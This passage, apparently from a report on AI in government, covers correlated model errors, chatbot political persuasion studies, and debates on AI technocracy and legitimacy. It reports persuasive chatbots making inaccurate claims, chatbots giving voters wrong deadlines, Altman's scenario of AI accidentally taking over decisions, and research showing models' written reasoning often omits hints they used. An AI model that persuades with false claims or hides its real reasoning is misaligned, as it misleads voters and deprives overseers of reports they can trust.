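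A rise of 0.1 in the services score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the probability of any recorded incident. The evidence is weak (p < 0.10, 80 observations). A second method, which could use only the six countries whose record changed during the period, also linked higher scores to a lower probability of incidents, with slightly stronger statistical evidence (p < 0.05, 48 observations). Among countries with recorded incidents, the score did not predict how many they had per inhabitant. Niu presents these results as a plausibility check, not as proof of causation.

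Fewer recorded failures could mean that officials hide them, perhaps unintentionally, because complaints go into an online form where the public can't see them. They could equally mean that the government fails less often. Niu concedes that the public record can't be used to tell which is true. The records may also be incomplete, since a database built on news reports will miss any failures that journalists don't cover or the compilers don't find.

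A more basic problem with the test is that the database covers AI failures of every kind, including those of private companies, while the UN score measures online services, not officials' use of AI. A driverless car crash counts as an incident, for example, and there is no obvious reason why better online government services would hide one.

Niu's better evidence is that harm has built up unnoticed in highly digital states, as it did with Robodebt. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, treating dual nationality as a warning sign, and wrongly accused thousands of families. Caseworkers could review the files, but in practice they could seldom overcome the presumption of guilt. We know about both cases because they eventually became public, so we can't use them to estimate how many administrations have no known scandal because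 they work well. Redoing a random sample of old decisions by hand, in countries with high and low scores, would be a much better test than counting headlines.

### The same adviser in every office

Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies can afford it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many applications now rely on these companies' models, which could create significant vulnerabilities. Chin and colleagues cite an 88 per cent market share for the three largest suppliers, a figure from Tully and colleagues (2025) that covers only businesses, not governments. Tully's firm, Menlo Ventures, is an investor in Anthropic, one of the three.

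Institutions that rely on the same AI supplier can make the same errors, which makes them less likely to catch each other's mistakes. If the finance ministry, the audit office and the opposition's researchers all use the same model to assess a pension reform, and it leaves out the same cost each time, their agreement will look like confirmation. Somebody would probably object if each had misjudged the reform in a different way.

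Buying AI models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Large and accurate models tended to make similar errors even when different companies had built them.

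A supplier can also change the adviser in every office at once by updating the model. Chin and colleagues recount that in early 2026 Stella Laurenzo, the AI director at the chipmaker AMD, publicly complained that Claude had become much worse after an update. She wrote that her team put in the same effort, but the model used 80 times as many requests to produce worse results. Her engineers noticed because bad code fails, but officials may not notice when policy advice gets slightly worse.

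### Altman's president and the old advisers

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the extreme version of this worry at a banking conference on 22 July 2025. He warned that the models could "kind of accidentally take over the world" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025), a danger he listed separately from enemies misusing AI and AI resisting being switched off. He imagined a president who can't do better than follow ChatGPT-7's recommendation but can't really understand it either. Even if following it were right every time, society would still have handed much of its decision-making to a system it doesn't understand.

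Altman compared this with chess. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov, a person and a computer together played better than either alone, but within two or three months, he said, the person was only making the computer worse. His dates are wrong, since two amateurs with ordinary computers won a well-known tournament for teams of people and computers in 2005, eight years after Kasparov's defeat. More importantly, chess games have clear results, so a player can find out that the machine is better, but a president can't run the same budget a thousand times and count the wins. She would have to defer to the machine because of its reputation, which it may have earned in other fields.

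Altman's company also sells the product he is worried about. Donald Kendal pointed out in The Washington Times (2025) that OpenAI was about to offer federal agencies a year of ChatGPT for one dollar. That doesn't make the worry wrong, but predicting that a product will outperform presidents also advertises it.

In October 2025 Altman returned to the subject in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. He now worried that a model talking to the whole world might subtly convince people of something without anybody intending it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor people are pretty hard to persuade.

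Ministers have always depended on their civil servants, so Altman's president would not be the first leader to rely on advisers, and AI could even reduce that dependence. In the example from Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser settled 81 per cent of decisions because the minister understood only one in ten. If she used AI to study the files herself and came to understand four in ten, the adviser's share would fall to 54 per cent. She could also ask a chatbot for the case against her own policy without starting a rumour that she doubts it. But AI makes her less dependent only if it describes the files accurately. If it doesn't, she will be relying on it as a second adviser while believing that its opinions are her own.

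Civil servants write slowly, which limits how much a minister has to check, and a careless memo often looks careless. A language model removes both of these accidental safeguards. Human advisers remember, leak and resign, so dissent tends to leave traces. The Robodebt royal commission could establish that lawyers had warned against the scheme because they had put their advice in writing. If a model leaves an objection out of a summary, nobody may know that the objection existed. On the other hand, software can log everything it does, while informal conversations between officials often go unrecorded.

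An AI adviser is also harder to replace once the people who could do its work have left. Chin and colleagues describe how Klarna, a payments company, cut its workforce and credited AI chatbots, then admitted it had gone too far and started hiring again. A company can recruit customer service staff in months, but a ministry that has lost the people who understood its pension system would need years to replace them.

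### Making advice checkable

Niu proposes that systems log the evidence behind each important recommendation. The log would list the documents that reached the model, those that the search found but dropped, and the passages it cut for length, with a reason for each exclusion. An auditor could then see, for example, that the system keeps excluding papers from coastal engineers, without needing access to the supplier's model. This would directly address the missing note on managed retreat. Niu hasn't tested the proposal, and someone would still have to read the logs.

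Staff can use a second opinion to decide which cases to check. Suppose the benefits office adds a second system that also errs in 5 per cent of cases, that its errors are independent of the first system's, and that each case needs only a yes or a no. The two systems will disagree about 19 times a day. Staff can check all 19 cases in under ten hours, and will miss only the errors that both systems make, about one every two days. If the second system is a copy of the first, the two will never disagree and staff will miss all ten daily errors. Real systems will fall between these extremes, and the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that two leading language models are far from independent. A person who works from the original documents is probably a better second opinion, though a slower one.

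Niu would also require a written counter-argument to each major recommendation and a pause before approval, so that signing takes some thought. There is some evidence that steps like these help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, for example by having them decide first. These reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation, but people liked the most effective designs least. A busy department would probably drop such steps unless a rule prevented it.

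Random audits are the easiest way to find out how common errors are. If the five staff check a total of 80 random cases a day, they will find about 20 errors in the 400 cases they check in a week, which puts the true error rate at roughly 3 to 7 per cent. If an update doubles the rate, they will find about 40 errors the following week. Most individual errors will still get through, but staff will know that something has changed.

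Audits of human officials have a good record. Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia and found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to certainty cut missing spending by eight percentage points. The audits worked partly because officials feared exposure. Software has no such fear, so an audit improves it only if the supplier or the ministry must act on the findings. Outsiders can find serious flaws in software. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019, cited in Niu) found that a widely used American health algorithm treated past costs as a measure of medical need and so gave Black patients lower priority than equally sick white patients.

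All these checks depend on someone recognising a wrong answer. Chin and colleagues therefore advise organisations to use AI mainly for operational goals and to be much more careful with strategic ones. An auditor can reopen a benefit claim and work out what the office should have paid. With the sea wall, she can confirm that the minister saw the right evidence, but it may not be clear whether the advice was good until there is a flood in thirty years' time.

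## How much can AI sway voters?

AI could also influence a government through the people who elect it. For that to happen, voters have to talk to a chatbot about politics, change their minds, still hold the new view on polling day, and vote. Enough of them have to move in the same direction to alter the result, and the winner has to govern differently from how the loser would have. Researchers have measured in great detail how well chatbots change minds, but they know much less about the other steps.

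### Why chatbots persuade

Suppose a voter thinks a new housing law will raise rents. Unlike a leaflet, a canvasser can respond to her concern, but he may not know the evidence and has many other homes to visit. A chatbot can reply within a second with several statistics about rents, then do the same for her next objection, at almost no extra cost.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested which of these advantages matter. They had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about nine points. This figure is the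 average change in ratings, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Someone who goes from 20 to 29 still disagrees.

Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to argue with facts and evidence. This moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers only told them to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values worked less well than simply trying to be persuasive. A chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote.

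Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A chatbot that already answers a voter's objections may gain little from knowing her age and party.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more. The researchers estimated that ten times the computing power would add 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5. They also took a small, freely available model and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised its effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group without a large company's resources could therefore probably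 build a persuasive chatbot.

### Tests before real elections

In Nature, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported similar experiments on voters' views of actual candidates. Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by only 1.5 points.

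Chatbots had larger effects among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, moving opposition voters by about ten points. AFP's *Studies* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author, as saying that about one in ten respondents in those countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. He added that intentions aren't votes. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them more wary or more willing to go along.

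Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reported that the biggest shift came in a test of 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. This makes sense because most Americans had held an opinion of Trump for years, but few had probably thought much about psychedelics law. The people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade. Chatbots may therefore matter most in local races and referendums, which get less attention. A referendum can also turn votes directly into law.

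### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people who were good at persuasion and had money at stake. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

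Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points, the winners of an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did, and in a later experiment it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

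The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards but remained about four points behind. They drew level only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits cut its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. The AI's lead might therefore be smaller in speech, because people can't take in 300 words a second, but the experiments used only text.

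Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. In the 2025 British study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a figure of about a third for Lin and colleagues' American experiment. A campaign would do best to have its conversations just before the vote. It could also repeat them, though nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

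### Persuasion and accuracy

The more persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 British study, fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate overall. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts, compared with 78 per cent when they gave it other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that about 30 per cent of the claims it made would be inaccurate.

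But lying doesn't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Rand thinks models make false claims because, when pressed for more and more evidence, they eventually run out of true ones. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Rand thinks this probably reflects the models' training data.

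Voters can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, people whose partner made many false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. But some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so a voter who talks to a chatbot instead of a campaigner could end up better informed.

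### From opinions to votes

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, giving their names and email addresses. Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had a neutral chat in the first study, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. But the approaches that changed the most minds weren't the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. In an election, chatbots might be more useful for getting supporters to vote than for converting opponents, although voting takes more effort than signing a petition.

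No published study appears to have measured the effect of conversations with AI on actual votes in the elections of 2025 or 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but these reports don't show that the technique works. Research on conventional campaigning gives reason to doubt that it does. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of conventional campaigning's persuasive effect in American general elections was zero.

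*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to field evidence on chatbots. It combined two survey experiments with a simulation of a real campaign, and considered both whether people would receive the message and whether they would accept it. The researchers concluded that chatbots probably weren't a substantial threat to democracy yet, because campaigns could reach far more people by traditional means, but that the risk would grow as more people used chatbots.

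Whether a chatbot can change an election result depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. Suppose 5 million people vote and the winner leads by 50,000. Each person who switches from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap by two votes, so 25,001 switches would reverse the result. If 3 per cent of the voters the chatbot reaches switch in that direction, reaching 10 per cent of those 5 million voters produces 15,000 switches, which is too few, while reaching 20 per cent produces 30,000, which is enough. If the leader were ahead by 500,000, reaching every voter would still produce only 150,000 of the 250,001 switches needed.

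The calculation flatters the chatbot in several ways:

- Effects fade. If the conversations take place a month before the vote and only a third of the switches last, 30,000 becomes 10,000. The campaign would then have to reach just over half the electorate.
- The leader can use a chatbot too. If hers wins back 21,000 voters, the runner-up's net gain is only 9,000.
- Voters have other things to do. The conversations in the 2026 experiments typically took 14 minutes, so reaching a million people would require over 230,000 hours of their attention. The researchers paid their participants, whereas a campaign has to find people willing to argue with its software for nothing.

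Even a reversed election changes policy only if the new winner wants something different and can get it through parliament and the courts.

### Who directs the persuasion?

When a party wins an election with the help of a persuasive chatbot, the party gains power, not the chatbot. The party's staff chose the message, and voters can remove the party at the next election. The harms of this near-term influence, such as lying to voters or giving rich campaigns an advantage, already exist in human politics, but AI could make them worse.

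Rival campaigns may not cancel each other out, even if they use identical software. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved opposing voters more than twice as far as the pro-Trump chatbot did. The candidates themselves may partly explain this, but a campaign with a similarly less persuasive chatbot would have to reach many more people to make up the difference.

Power could also move to the companies that supply the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer can decide which positions its model will argue for, so it could favor one party even if both had equal access. They also note that cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with well-funded opponents.

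### Chatbots as voting advisers

Things would be different if most voters asked the same chatbot for advice and it unintentionally leaned slightly to one side. No campaign would be behind the slant, so opponents wouldn't know whom to answer. If 60 per cent of the 5 million voters consulted the chatbot and its slant made a net 1 per cent of those people switch, that would be 30,000 votes, enough to reverse the close election. The slant could affect every race on the ballot, and the next election too. It would matter less that the effect fades, because people would keep asking the chatbot for advice.

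Some voters already use chatbots to help them choose candidates. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot declined to tell him how to vote but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. On immigration, it gave him a detailed record for the sitting senator and much less for her challenger, about whom less detailed information was publicly available. A chatbot's answers can thus favour the better-documented candidate even without political bias.

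About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 per cent of those users search for information with them, according to Pew figures that NPR cites. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) estimated that before Britain's 2024 election, 13 per cent of eligible voters had used AI to find political information relevant to their choice. In their experiments, using AI improved people's political knowledge as much as doing their own internet searches.

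Evidence of political slant in language models is mixed and mostly concerns models that companies have since replaced. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 review by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, reported that models tended to give progressive and libertarian answers to multiple-choice political questionnaires. It warned that such tests exaggerate slant because they force a model to pick a side, while in ordinary use it usually gives a balanced answer. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) avoided this problem by asking more than 10,000 Americans to rate written answers from 24 models. On 18 of 30 political questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though answers that seem slanted may not change anyone's vote.

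In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024), 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with three language models that hadn't been told to persuade anyone. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. That is a large shift for conversations that weren't meant to persuade, but the researchers started the discussions, and voters who choose their own questions might get different answers. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, told NPR that a chatbot might instead select whatever reinforces the way a user already leans. If so, chatbots would make both sides more confident without changing the election result much.

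Chatbots' errors about voting are better documented than their political slant. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on tests of seven chatbots and AI search tools by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy. In October 2026, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Some chatbots provided lists of candidates to vote for. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which error rates on basic information reached 48 per cent.

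Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. For a congressional election in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of their testing through a developer connection, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the developer connection with the ordinary website and found similar results.

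If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, she can check it on an official website. A slant in the chatbot's answers is harder to check, because she would have to know what a fair answer looks like. But she can ask a different chatbot or read a newspaper, and the developer can retrain the model. The slant would become a loss of control only if voters and institutions could no longer correct it or do without the chatbot.

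## Would people choose to be governed by AI, and would its rule be legitimate?

Voters might hand political decisions to AI on purpose, because they expect it to govern better than politicians do. They could elect a party that promised this, or approve it in a referendum.

The case for handing political decisions to AI starts from familiar complaints about human officials. A finance minister can't trace how a new tax will affect millions of households. She faces an election within a few years, whereas a pension reform may take decades to produce benefits. She may also favour friends and donors, which was Edi Rama's argument for giving the AI system Diella a role in Albanian public tenders. An official who chooses which travellers to search may single out minorities without being aware of it. Software has no career to protect and can process far more information than any minister. Psychologists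 have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts do, although prediction is only part of governing.

### Sætra's defence of AI technocracy

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues for a technocracy (rule by technical experts) in which the experts are machines. He starts from three premises. First, the initial task of politics is to find a society's fundamental values, which are the standard for judging policies. Second, governments should adopt the policies that best meet that standard. Third, AI is better than people at finding such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economics. He concludes that AI should make policy in those areas, while people keep the power to set its goals.

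Sætra assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI could make better policy than human experts. He imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box", which turns goals and constraints into policies. In rigorous tests the box has clearly beaten human experts and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. If AI never becomes as good as the box, he writes, readers can ignore his paper. His closest real example is the AI Economist, a 2020 system that designed taxes for a simulated economy, where it raised productivity while reducing inequality.

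He considers five objections. People may need to take part in politics to live well, and may not accept a government in which they have no part. Machines may be unfit to make moral decisions. Nobody may understand the decisions, and nobody may be accountable for them. He mostly replies by comparing AI with existing governments rather than an ideal one. Most citizens already have little part in making policy, and politicians already accept advice from economists that they can't follow. A ban on machine decisions that affect people's wellbeing would also rule out self-driving cars. To keep AI accountable, he suggests making its producers legally responsible or creating a human council to control it. He even thinks more people might take part in politics, because a debate about what society should value is easier to join than one about the tax code.

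The defence depends on several conditions. People must decide the society's values and direction democratically. Somebody must monitor the system for bias and unintended effects, and be able to step in during a crisis. (Sætra notes that Covid-19 disrupted many models because they were trained on normal behaviour.) There must also be a backup in case the AI fails or people want to use less of it. Sætra calls the defence shallow partly because it leaves out discrimination, liberty and other issues.

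The weak point is that values are hard to separate from policies. Suppose citizens tell the box to raise average income while keeping poverty below 8 per cent, and it recommends closing forty village schools. The instructions did not protect the schools because nobody had thought it necessary. Citizens can add that protection, but the same thing may happen with bus routes next year. They must either let the box make some political decisions or write instructions so detailed that they are arguing about policy again. Some critics go further and deny that political questions have correct answers to compute.

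In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), the computer scientist Bryan Ford accepts machine learning in the low-level mechanisms of government but sees no legitimate role for it in setting policy. On this view, AI could time the traffic lights, but people would decide whether buses get priority over cars.

Sætra's council would also have a hard job, because it couldn't follow the AI's reasoning and would have to judge by results, which may come too late. Sætra says that politicians would not control their machines as they now control their civil servants. His requirement that people can step in and scale back the AI therefore matters most, because it keeps his technocracy at level 3.

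### How many people want this?

The best-known evidence of public support comes from *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), by Spain's IE University, which surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China in January 2021. It asked how they would feel about having fewer national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". In Europe 51 per cent were in favour, though only 16 per cent were strongly in favour. Support was 75 per cent in China and 40 per cent in the United States. Over 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported the idea, while most people over 55 opposed it.

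The university headlined its press release *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, but the proposal in the survey question would have kept some human members. The question also combined using AI with having fewer politicians, which is popular by itself. Four months earlier, about 70 per cent of voters in an Italian referendum had approved cutting the number of members of parliament by more than a third, without replacing any of them with AI. The question also described the AI as serving the respondent's interests, which a sceptic would doubt. With about 250 people per country on average, each national figure could easily be off by six percentage points, so it is unclear whether the idea had majority support in France or Poland.

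The same people were much less keen on letting AI decide their own cases. IE University told them that AI is often more accurate than humans, then asked whether they would rather have AI or a human decide on their welfare payments.

| Country | In favour of giving some seats in parliament to AI (%) | Would rather have AI decide their welfare payments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 41 |
| Italy | 59 | 37 |
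| Estonia | 56 | 37 |
| Poland | 55 | 31 |
| France | 52 | 24 |
| Sweden | 47 | 32 |
| Germany | 46 | 24 |
| Netherlands | 44 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 22 |
| United States | 40 | 30 |

The two questions aren't strictly comparable, since one is about sharing power and the other is about choosing between a human and a machine. But if people thought AI was the better decision maker, they would presumably want it to handle their own claims too. Some of the support for AI in parliament is probably a protest against politicians. Oscar Jonsson, who worked on the survey, blamed a decades-long decline of belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). When asked what would most improve people's belief in democracy, Europeans in the survey put ending corruption first.

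An earlier survey, IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019), asked people in eight countries whether they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. The wording and the list of countries changed between the two surveys, so the apparent doubling of support in two years may not reflect a change in opinion.

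People show less enthusiasm for AI alone in experiments that specify who decides. Starke and Lünich (2020) had 572 people each judge one of three arrangements for European Union decisions: politicians alone, AI alone, or both together. People rated the mixed arrangement about as highly as politicians alone for the quality of the process and the results, though they thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

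Support may also depend on who is in government. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (2024) surveyed about 700 Israelis during the crisis over their right-wing government's judicial reform and found left-wing respondents more favourable to AI in government. They may have been comparing AI with ministers they opposed.

Few people have backed AI in real elections. Denmark's Synthetic Party, with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its public face, promised in 2022 to carry out a platform that AI had derived from the programmes of fringe parties. According to Open's *AI and Democracy*, the party hoped to represent the 20 per cent of Danes who don't usually vote, but didn't collect enough signatures to get on the ballot. Most new fringe parties fail, so this is weak evidence that voters reject AI rule.

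Officials can hand over decisions without asking the public. In Poland, an automated system recommended what help job centres should give each unemployed person. Clerks were supposed to review its recommendations but questioned fewer than one in a hundred, according to *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*. The system was therefore close to level 3 in practice, although it was officially level 2.

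### An AI agent for every voter

Other proposals would replace elected representatives but keep the voters. The physicist César Hidalgo wants each citizen to have an AI agent that represents their political preferences. The agents would negotiate to settle disagreements and write the laws. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, discuss a range of such proxies in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The modest version would advise a citizen on how to vote. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and pass legislation, consulting each owner on the issues that person cares about most.

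A proxy would start with information about a voter, such as her past votes and what she has told it. It would use this to predict her answer to a new question and estimate how likely the prediction is to be right. If that likelihood was high enough, the proxy would vote for her. Otherwise it would ask her. She could test it by having it predict her answers before she gives them, then decide how often it should consult her.

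Say she has twice supported more money for schools, opposed a fuel tax and complained about her rent. Her town now proposes a property tax to pay for rental housing. Her record gives reasons to vote either way, so a well-made proxy would ask her how to vote. A bad one might conclude from the fuel tax that she dislikes all taxes and confidently vote against the housing, when she opposed the fuel tax only because she drives to work.

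In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model can stand in for a person. They had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave the transcripts to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched about 69 per cent of their answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. An AI proxy with a perfect record of what a person said can therefore still misrepresent her, because she may have changed her mind.

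Random mistakes would do little harm in a large vote, but mistakes that all go the same way could reverse the result. Suppose every voter uses a proxy and 52 per cent support a proposal. If the proxies misread one voter in twenty on each side, the proposal will still pass with 51.8 per cent. If they misread one supporter in twenty and no opponents, it will fail with 49.4 per cent. A shared slant is quite possible if many of the proxies run on the same company's model, and someone who broke into that company's systems might be able to create one deliberately.

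A voter who checked her proxy's votes to catch such errors would be doing the work the proxy was meant to spare her. Schneier and Sanders imagine ballots with hundreds of questions, and at ten minutes each, 300 questions would take her 50 hours. Ted Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University, makes a related objection to Hidalgo's plan in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026). He argues that the experts who design the algorithms would become kingmakers. Voting is probably the only legitimate way to give them that power, so citizens would end up with representatives again.

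Schneier and Sanders worry most that people would lose the habit of democracy. A voter may have no preference about rental housing until she hears a tenant and a landlord disagree at a public meeting. If AI proxies hold the debate instead, she never hears either of them, and she could come to hold an opinion only because she believed her proxy's guess that she already held it.

### From rule by experts to rule by algorithms

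Even if AI governed well, it might have no right to govern. A government is legitimate if it has the right to make and enforce rules, not just the power. Some philosophers judge legitimacy by results and others by procedure, for example by whether the people affected can understand and contribute to a decision. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), thinks both matter. A court that reached more accurate verdicts by mistreating witnesses wouldn't be legitimate, and neither would one that treated everybody with respect but reached terrible decisions.

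By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit people's part in them. He isn't talking about machines that seize power. He models his argument on the work of David Estlund, who asked whether people who judge governments by results must accept epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. As Danaher sets it out, the argument for epistocracy has four steps:

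1. There are good and bad outcomes, whatever procedure produced them, and they are a standard for judging how a society makes public decisions.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what the good outcomes are.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when authority lies with an elite of the knowledgeable.

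Estlund resists this conclusion. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) his answer to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Power over people needs a justification that they can understand and reasonably accept, and the expert's superior knowledge doesn't provide one. He adds that an educated elite may have biases that nobody can fully identify. Danaher extends the point about understanding to algorithms:

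5. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in decisions and understand them.
6. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
7. Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates premise 6 with Amazon's warehouses. Software there assigns each item to wherever there is space, so a book may sit next to a frying pan. This is efficient, and workers know roughly why Amazon does it, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that government could become similarly hard to understand. Trade secrets and official secrecy hide the workings of many systems, machine learning produces rules that even its programmers struggle to interpret, and each system interacts with many others. If a program selects people for tax audits, Danaher thinks a citizen must be able to challenge the factors it uses.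 She would need to know more than that it finds likely tax evaders, though not every detail of how it works.

Danaher was writing before language models, which can give reasons in plain English. Those reasons don't necessarily answer his concern, because they may not be the real ones. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company has since replaced, used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

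### Resistance and accommodation

One response to the threat is to block and dismantle the systems, which Danaher calls resistance. He doubts that this is practical, because people rely on the technology every day and often don't notice it. He also doubts that it would be right, because it would remove the systems' benefits along with their opacity. An understaffed tax agency, for example, can use algorithms to find evasion that would otherwise cost public services money. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar, argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' prejudices, and suspects that some people prefer human discretion because it favours them. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this argument, since programmers can build prejudice into software, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed.

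The alternative is accommodation, which means keeping the systems while helping people to understand and take part. Danaher examines four ways to do this. The most practical is a right to human review, which European law already gave people in some form. But reviewers can't check a system that nobody can interpret. If a few experts can interpret it, citizens and judges would have to trust them, which replaces algocracy (rule by algorithm) with epistocracy (rule by the knowledgeable). Drugs or implants that improved people's thinking might make them less dependent on experts, but even the cleverest human couldn't follow a process with billions of components. Citizens could also record officials as officials record them, but recording a meeting wouldn't show how an algorithm works.

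Finally, everybody could have a personal AI to explain the other AIs. Danaher objects that governments and large companies would have far more data than citizens, who would depend on whoever built their assistants, and that the best human partners of chess computers tended to defer to the machine. He regards physically merging people with computers as fanciful. He thinks some combination of review and enhancement may be the most viable solution, but he isn't optimistic about getting it in time.

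Sætra replies that few people understand how governments work now, so an opaque AI that produced better results and left everything else unchanged would still be an improvement. Danaher had anticipated this argument. He thinks today's dependence on experts is a compromise we should try to reduce, and that algorithms could make it much worse. They disagree about what AI should be compared with, so evidence that it makes better policy wouldn't settle the argument.

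### Is opacity the real problem?

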